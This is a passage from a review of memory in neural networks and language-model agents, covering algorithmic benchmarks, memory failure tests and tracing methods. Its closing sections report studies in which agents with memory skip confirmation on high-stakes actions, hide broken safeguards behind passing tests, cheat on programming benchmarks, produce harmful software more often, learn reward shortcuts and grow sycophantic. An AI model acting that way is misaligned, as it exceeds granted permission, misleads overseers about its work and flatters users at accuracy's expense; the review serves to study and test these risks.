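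| Task | Memory needed | Simple recurrent network | With a stack | With a tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of *b*s | Fixed states | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | Stack | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
| Writing a string twice | Tape | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
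| Binary addition | Tape | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| Sorting five kinds of symbol | Tape | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

The first three designs mostly follow the ranking, and the exceptions have plausible explanations. Multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, which is more steps than any of these networks had. The sorting task has only five kinds of symbol, so five counters are enough to solve it, and LSTMs can learn to count.

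Transformers fit the ranking badly, since they failed even at checking whether a string has an even number of *b*s. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the failures come from the codes that mark each symbol's position, because longer inputs produce codes that did not appear in training. In the string-reversing transformer, the activations for length 50 resembled those for length 40, but those for length 150 were completely different.

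Some successful networks also worked internally as the theory predicts. On the reversing task, the stack networks pushed until the input ended and then popped. On arithmetic, they saved the latest result at each opening bracket and retrieved it at the closing one. When checking for an even number of *b*s, which needs no stack, they never pushed. The tape networks were harder to interpret.

However, two of the tape design's five actions jump left or right by exactly the length of the input, so the network doesn't have to work out how far to move. Such jumps are a large part of the procedure for writing a string twice. The network could also get extra steps to work on its tape before producing the output. The results show that a network can learn the tasks with these tools, but it might not learn them with a plain tape.

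Nam and Seo (2023) used the DNC, which Delétang and colleagues didn't test, as a baseline for their own designs in *Neural Attention Memory*. They trained on sequences of up to 10 digits and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. On sequences of 14 to 16 digits, the DNC scored 100% on palindromes (a test of reversing a sequence), 60.1% on deleting the zeros from a sequence, and 0% on continuing a Fibonacci sequence, which requires addition.

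An LSTM with attention but no writable memory scored 100%, 63.6% and 0% on the same tests, so the DNC's perfect score on palindromes isn't evidence that the task needs an external memory. The DNC scored only 46.9% on Fibonacci with 5 to 10 digits, so its failure on that task isn't mainly due to length.

### Memories that update while the model runs

*Titans* (2025), by researchers at Google, describes a language model whose memory is a small neural network that keeps learning as the model reads. In one of its tests, the model has to retrieve an item hidden in a long text after reading it. In one version of this test, the memory alone scored 90.4% on texts of about 2,000 tokens and 80.6% on texts of about 16,000. Combining it with attention raised these scores to 98.2% and 95.2%. Three other designs scored between 42.2% and 78.8% on the shorter texts and 0% on the longer ones.

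In this test, the model has to retain one item through a lot of irrelevant text. Unlike in copying or sorting, it doesn't have to repeat a procedure more times than it did in training. A high score shows that the model retains the item, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a longer chain of operations.

In *Titans Revisited*, an independent team, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), built their own version of Titans because there was no public code and they found the original description ambiguous. They tested it on filling in missing words, forecasting time series and recommending items to users. It didn't always beat established models, which they attribute to the way it splits the input into chunks, but attention with the memory consistently did better than attention alone. This supports the claim that the memory is useful, but it doesn't confirm the scores on long texts,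 which measure something different from these three tasks.

### How much a score can settle

A network can get a perfect score and still fail on inputs that were not in the test. Ofner and Kern used 640 random inputs at each length. A network that fails on one input in a thousand would get all 640 right about 53% of the time.

Testing on random strings also misses whole kinds of input. In a random string of 500 *a*s and *b*s, the longest run of one letter is typically about nine, so a test will practically never include 50 *a*s in a row, and a network might fail on such strings.

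Every test also stops at some length. Even with flawless addressing, the copying NTM would fail once its 128 slots were full. Delétang and colleagues regard success far beyond the training lengths as strong evidence of a correct algorithm, but they acknowledge that they can't claim success at every length without extracting the automaton a network implements. Sun and colleagues extracted automata from their small stack networks.

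A design's score may also be a poor guide to how a particular network performs. On the differences task, one of Ofner and Kern's ordinary DNCs averaged 100% over lengths 2 to 45, while the median was 80%. Delétang and colleagues report the best run because they want to know whether a design can learn the task. When scores are averaged across runs, few of the tasks that need a stack or tape reach their 90% threshold for success.

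The best result also depends on the number of runs. For each task, Delétang and colleagues trained 30 stack networks but 180 tape networks, because the tape design had more settings to try. If every run had a 2% chance of success, the best of 30 would succeed 45% of the time and the best of 180 would succeed 97% of the time. This imbalance makes small differences between designs hard to interpret. It can't explain why only the tape networks learned to write a string twice, since a stack isn't enough for that even in theory.

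Failures are just as ambiguous. The copying NTM fails at length 120 because of an addressing error, and it would fail at 140 because it runs out of slots, but no one could tell the two causes apart from the score alone. Finding the faulty part usually requires changing one thing and testing again. Nam and Seo did this with one of their own designs, a tape whose read and write positions can move one step or jump to a slot chosen by content. The model scored 71.5% on the longest Fibonacci sequences. When they trained a version without the jump, that score fell to 1.1%, while the scores for palindromes and deleting zeros stayed at 100%.

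## Testing and tracing language-model agents that keep a memory

Nam and Seo changed one part and tested again. This method is practical when a run takes a few dozen steps, but a language-model agent that keeps a memory store may take hundreds of conversations to reach the state in which it fails.

The entries in its store are usually readable, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, count auditability among the advantages of external memory. But many agents rewrite what people tell them before they store it, and rewrite it again later. A typical system works in three steps:

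1. A language model reads the latest messages and extracts or summarises what seems worth keeping.
2. The system compares the result with the store, then adds an entry, rewrites an old one, deletes one or leaves the store alone.
3. When a question arrives, a search selects a few entries, and a language model answers with them in its input.

Deng and colleagues write this as

$$S_j = U(S_{j-1}, m_j), \qquad C = R(S_n, q), \qquad \hat a = Q(q, C)$$

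Here $S_j$ is the store after message $m_j$, and $U$ covers the first two steps. $R$ is the search for question $q$, $C$ is what it returns, and $Q$ is the model that produces the answer $\hat a$. After 500 messages, the store has been updated 500 times, and any update can damage an older entry. If each message had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling a particular entry, that entry would survive 500 messages only 61% of the time. Someone who opens the store sees only the entry's current wording, not the wording it replaced.

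### Which step fails?

In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) built tests to separate three kinds of failure. A *summary failure* loses an important detail, as when "deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts". In a *storage failure*, a fact never reaches the store, or an outdated one stays there. In a *retrieval failure*, the right entry is in the store but the search doesn't return it. They also count *reasoning failures*, in which the answering model has the right entries but misuses them.

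Their five datasets cover four tasks (the first two rows are versions of one task):

| Dataset | What the system has to remember | Intended target | Main errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-Facts (Easy) | A habit and its condition, stated in one sentence of a short essay | Summary | Summary |
| Conditional-Facts (Hard) | The same kind of rule, spread over three separate sentences | Summary | Summary |
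| Coexisting-Facts | Two to five compatible preferences from separate conversations | Storage and retrieval | Retrieval |
| Persona-Retrieval | Details about one person, with some questions about somebody else | Storage | Summary (storage in Mem0) |
| Long-Hop | A chain of linked facts from separate conversations | Retrieval | Retrieval |

A language model acting as judge receives the question, the right answer, the whole memory store and the retrieved entries. It then checks, in order, whether the store contains any trace of the fact, whether the important details survived, whether the search returned the entry and whether the answering model used it. The first check that fails determines the type of error.

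One of the essays says that a man called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. One system retrieved two entries, which recorded that he builds automatons and that he keeps a chart of his motivation. Neither included the threshold, so the model could only guess whether he would start one at 5 out of 10. Both entries are easy to read, but a reader couldn't tell from them that a number is missing.

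The four systems that Garg and colleagues tested had different weaknesses. In Mem0, a language model issues commands to add, update or delete short facts. It did well on coexisting preferences and poorly on conditions and chains of facts. When it received a long description of a person, it issued too few commands, so many details never reached the store. StructMem, which stores entities and relations as a graph, was strong on conditions and chains but did very badly on coexisting preferences. A-MEM writes long descriptive notes, which reduced summary failures but used far more tokens and didn't help with retrieval. SimpleMem's errors, like those of StructMem and A-MEM, came almost entirely from summarising and retrieval. (The paper describes SimpleMem inconsistently, in one place as compressing conversations and in another as storing them word for word.)

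Chains of facts are hard to retrieve with a single search. In one example, Carlos loves rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. When asked what he ends up doing on the afternoons he loves, the system retrieved only the first of the three facts. The last fact has little in common with the question, so a search for similar text is unlikely to find it. A Memory Network follows such chains by searching again with what it has just read. A graph can also help, because the search can follow links from one fact to the next.

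Retrieving up to 20 entries instead of 5 helped mainly with coexisting preferences. Giving the memory system a stronger language model brought little or no gain and sometimes made the results worse, partly because stronger models can write longer entries. At least three of the four models compared were small, so this finding may not extend to the largest models.

Garg and colleagues also tested a baseline that stores every conversation word for word, so it can't make summary or storage errors. It did best on the conditional facts, where the other systems lost details, and worst on chains and coexisting preferences, because an exact record can be hard to search when nothing links scattered facts.

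The types of failure are harder to separate than the design suggests. In one published example, the store records that Pixel often watches birds from the kitchen windowsill, but not that this is the only place Pixel does so. Garg and colleagues call this a storage failure. Under their own rules it should be a summary failure, since the fact reached the store but lost a detail. People who checked 364 of the judge's classifications agreed with 98.4% of them, but none of the 364 was a reasoning failure, so the check doesn't measure how well the judge recognises those.

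The comparison between the easy and hard conditional facts is also flawed. Garg and colleagues attribute any difference in scores to how the rule is spread across sentences. But the right answer is "no" for 68 of the 100 easy questions and only 51 of the hard ones, so a system that always answered "no" would do better on the easy version without remembering anything.

### Following an error through the updates

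A benchmark like this one can show which mistakes a system tends to make. To find the cause of a particular wrong answer, Deng and colleagues record everything the system does. Developers add tracing statements to its code, which produce a graph with two kinds of node. A *variable* is a piece of data, such as a message, a stored entry or a prompt. An *operation*, such as a search, an update or a call to a language model, turns some variables into others. When an update rewrites an entry, the graph keeps both versions. The average graph has about 2,260 nodes.

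Suppose that in session 3 a user tells a travel assistant that they want an aisle seat on long flights and a window seat on short ones. In session 12 they mention that they enjoyed the window seat on a short flight to Paris. In session 40 they ask for a flight to Tokyo, and the assistant books a window seat. The relevant part of the graph would be:

| Operation | Session | Input | Output | Correct, given its input? |
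|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract | 3 | Message about seats | "Aisle on long flights, window on short ones" | Yes |
| 2. Add | 3 | That fact | First version of the entry, with the same words | Yes |
| 3. Extract | 12 | Message about Paris | "Enjoyed a window seat to Paris" | Yes |
| 4. Update | 12 | First version and the new fact | Second version: "Likes window seats" | No |
| 5. Search | 40 | Request and store | Second version | Yes |
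| 6. Answer | 40 | Request and second version | Books a window seat | Yes |

Nothing in session 40 looks wrong, because the search found the relevant entry and the assistant followed it. But the graph links that entry to the update 28 sessions earlier, where the preference for aisle seats disappeared.

Deng and colleagues want to find the *earliest decisive faulty operation*. An operation qualifies if it meets three conditions:

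- its output is wrong;
- every operation upstream of it worked correctly;
- the final answer would be right if this operation had produced the correct output and everything downstream had worked perfectly.

If several operations qualify, the earliest one counts. In the example, the update in session 12 qualifies. The operations before it were correct, and if the entry had kept its original wording, a perfect search and a perfect answer would have led to an aisle seat.

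The last condition describes an idealised rerun that nobody performs. Deng and colleagues explain that replaying all the later operations would take too much computation, and that one of them might still fail after the repair. In the example, a real rerun would process sessions 13 to 40 again, and a remark in session 20 might cause the same bad update.

Assuming that everything downstream works perfectly can also lead to blaming the wrong step. Suppose the update had changed the entry to "Aisle on long flights". The update is faulty because it loses the preference for short flights, but the entry still has what the assistant needs for Tokyo. The assistant then ignores the entry and books a window seat. The idealised rerun corrects the assistant's mistake along with the update, so the update counts as decisive even though correcting it alone would not change the booking. Annotators can avoid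 this by disregarding faults that don't matter to the question, but the label then depends on their judgement of what mattered.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a narrower test. Researchers let an agent work in a simulated environment until it first commits to an action. They then freeze that action, change one fact the agent took for granted, and execute the action. If the outcome changes, the action depended on that fact. They also test pairs of facts. For example, if an agent deletes a folder because it remembers two backups, removing either backup alone does no harm, but removing both makes the deletion destructive. The agent doesn't choose again after the change, so the test can show which remembered facts must be true for the action to be safe, but not what the agent would have done with a different memory.

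### How often tracing finds the fault

Deng and colleagues ran four memory systems on conversations from three public benchmarks and collected 1,514 wrong answers. The *long-context* system keeps the conversation itself in the model's input, up to 32,000 tokens. The *RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation) system stores unaltered chunks of conversation and searches them. The other two systems are Mem0 and EverMemOS. EverMemOS has a more elaborate search, in which a language model judges whether the results are sufficient and writes new queries if they aren't.

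Three annotators from the research team examined each of 230 answers marked wrong to collect 160 failures, 40 from each system. The other 70, about 30%, had nothing to do with the memory system. The benchmark's question or reference answer was at fault in 67 of them, and the automatic grader in 3.

The labels for the 160 cases aren't certain either. Pairs of annotators disagreed on between 3% and 46% of cases before discussing the difficult ones. The annotation software also showed them the predictions of a preliminary automatic tracer, which may have influenced their labels.

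Deng and colleagues compared three ways for a language model to find the faulty operation. The simplest is to read the log all at once. In their graph method, MemTrace, software first searches for up to eight messages likely to contain the needed information, using the question and the correct answer. The model starts from these messages and the question, follows the links and judges each operation on the way. A variant called MemTrace-OBS drops the links and lets the model search the list of operations for words or patterns. With GPT-5.4, the three methods named the right operation this often:

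| Memory system | Log read at once | Graph method | Search variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context | 0.0% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| RAG | 52.5% | 65.8% | 87.5% |
| Mem0 | 5.0% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| EverMemOS | 17.5% | 7.5% | 35.0% |
| **All cases** | 18.8% | 38.1% | 46.3% |
| Tokens per case | 1.17 million | 1.88 million | 0.30 million |
| Minutes per case | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

RAG is the easiest system to trace because it stores everything unaltered, so only retrieval or answering can fail. The search variant works well on RAG because the model tends to search for words from the correct answer and go straight to the last few operations. The graph method does better on Mem0 and the long-context system, where more of the errors happen early. On EverMemOS, it identified the type of error, such as a failed retrieval, in 55% of cases, but the specific operation that failed in only 7.5%.

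In the method that reads the log at once, the model received only the last 600,000 tokens, although the logs typically exceed a million and those of the more complex systems approach ten million. In many cases, the faulty operation was probably not in its input. The low score therefore shows only that the end of the log isn't enough, and leaves open whether a model could find the fault in a complete log.

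The choice of model matters as much as the method. The search variant did better than the graph method with GPT-5.4, but with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini it found only 9.4% of the faulty operations, while the graph method found 14.2%. Even with GPT-5.4, the search variant was wrong more often than right, though stronger models may well do better.

When Deng and colleagues gave the graph method the messages that contain the answer and a short description of how the memory system works, its accuracy on the three systems other than long-context rose from 44.2% to 58.3%. But developers of a deployed agent usually don't have those messages, or even the correct answer. When the software searches with the agent's own wrong answer instead of the correct one, it finds 62.2% of the relevant messages, down from 70.3%.

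### Using the traces for repairs

Even an unreliable tracer can help improve a system, because its errors may average out over many failures. Deng and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to trace Mem0's failures on three long conversations, this time with the extra information. After each conversation, a language model rewrote only the prompts used in the operations identified as causes of failure. Accuracy on separate test conversations rose from 59.08% to 66.70%.

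They also had the prompts rewritten without tracing. The model that rewrote them was then given only the final answering step but still had to revise all three of Mem0's prompts, and accuracy fell to 44.73%. That makes this a weak baseline, and revising only the answering prompt would have been fairer. The gain with tracing is still good evidence, because the researchers ran Mem0 again with the new prompts. This is the closest they come to the missing rerun, although it tests the traced causes as a group and can't confirm any single one.

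GPT-5.4 also used the traces to write a report on Mem0's recurring faults. Several were damaging updates like the one in the travel example. Mem0 had recorded that a user's new tennis racket came from a sports shop downtown, then rewrote the entry to say that the user was working on their game with a new racket. When someone later asked where the racket came from, the answer was gone. In another case, a second visit to a car show replaced the first, as though there had been only one. (Deng and colleagues warn that the report may contain small errors because the tracing does.)

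Other faults followed from Mem0's instructions. Its extraction prompt limits extraction to facts in the user's messages. When an assistant recommended music venues in Portland, Mem0 stored none of them, so no later search could find them. Anyone who read the prompt could have predicted this without running the agent. It is much harder to predict which entry the next update will damage, because a language model decides which entries to change.

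### Does an agent behave differently as its memory fills?

Updates can also affect what an agent will do. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that maintaining a memory can change which information survives, whom an entry is attributed to and what it may be used for. For example, "don't ask for confirmation during this clean-up" gives permission for one task. If a summary turns it into "the user doesn't want confirmation requests", the agent has a general permission that nobody gave. Summaries lost conditions in much the same way in the tests by Garg and colleagues.

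*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports this kind of failure in experiments without an attacker. When a user asked agents to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agents later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. Requests for kindness led them to endorse incorrect work, and a legitimate repair to a software test led them to hide broken safeguards behind passing tests. The failures arose both when agents wrote memories and when they acted on them.

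On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, even the stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more when they had a memory. However, the experiments mostly used one family of models, in scenarios designed to provoke harmful effects over fairly short periods. The results show that ordinary memories can cause such behaviour, but not how often this happens in normal use.

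*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared a coding agent before and after it had built up a memory of strategies from earlier work. The test, RedCode-Gen, asks for harmful software. With the memory in its input, the agent's refusals fell by 45%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful software rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A developer who tried 100 such requests with an empty memory would have had a 55% chance of seeing the agent produce none.

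The same paper describes a second effect, in which an agent learns shortcuts from actions that earned good results before. Suppose customers gave a service agent high ratings whenever it issued a refund. Its memory would then contain many highly rated refunds, and it might start offering refunds to people who had only asked a question.

A memory gives the model information about past work but also lengthens its input, so it helps to compare an agent that has a memory store with one that reads the same history in another form. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) does this for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Its test conversations contain a user's misconception, and a later question tests whether the model repeats it. Across three memory systems and five language models, using memory increased sycophancy compared with reading the plain chat history. The step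 that extracts memories from the conversation caused a substantial part of the increase.

One possible reason is that extraction can separate a mistaken belief from its correction. A system that stores only facts from the user's messages, as Mem0 is prompted to do, would keep the mistaken belief and discard the assistant's correction. But an agent's answer should sometimes depend on what the user believes or prefers, so *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell when to ignore a retrieved memory, limit its influence, update it or use it.

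Memory can also make an agent safer. In *RedDebate* (2025), language models debate how to respond to risky prompts and store the safety feedback for later use. The paper also checks whether a store full of warnings makes a model refuse harmless questions. Whether memory makes an agent more or less safe therefore depends at least partly on what the agent has stored.

### What a test with an empty memory leaves out

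Testing an agent with an empty store can miss behaviour that appears only when it has something to retrieve. Most agents start with an empty store, and testing them in that state is convenient because every run begins the same way. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces and stores successful sequences of actions. With one of the language models tested, the agent reused stored sequences about 12% of the time in the first of five rounds and more than 30% later, so a test in the first round would examine an agent that seldom uses its memory.

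Tracking an agent over time doesn't isolate the effect of its memory, because other things change too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies agents that accumulate harmless memories over many unrelated tasks. If an email agent makes more unsafe choices in its third month, its memory may be responsible, or the later tasks may be riskier. Giving the same tasks to a copy of the agent without a memory separates these explanations. If the agent with a memory makes 12 unsafe choices in 100 late tasks and the copy makes 9, only the difference of 3 is evidence about the effect of memory.

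*Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (2026) finds that evaluations of forecasting agents usually compare complete systems instead of the same agent with and without a persistent memory. The results of these evaluations may show that a system works well, but not what its memory contributes.

A comparison at a single point can also mislead, because the agent's memory keeps changing after the test. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) presents a method for testing agents through successive updates, to see whether they keep what they have learned and drop rules that no longer apply. The number of updates may matter a great deal for safety. In one simulation in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a service agent added to its memory while dealing with users for 100 rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed, so a test at round 50 would have missed the collapse.
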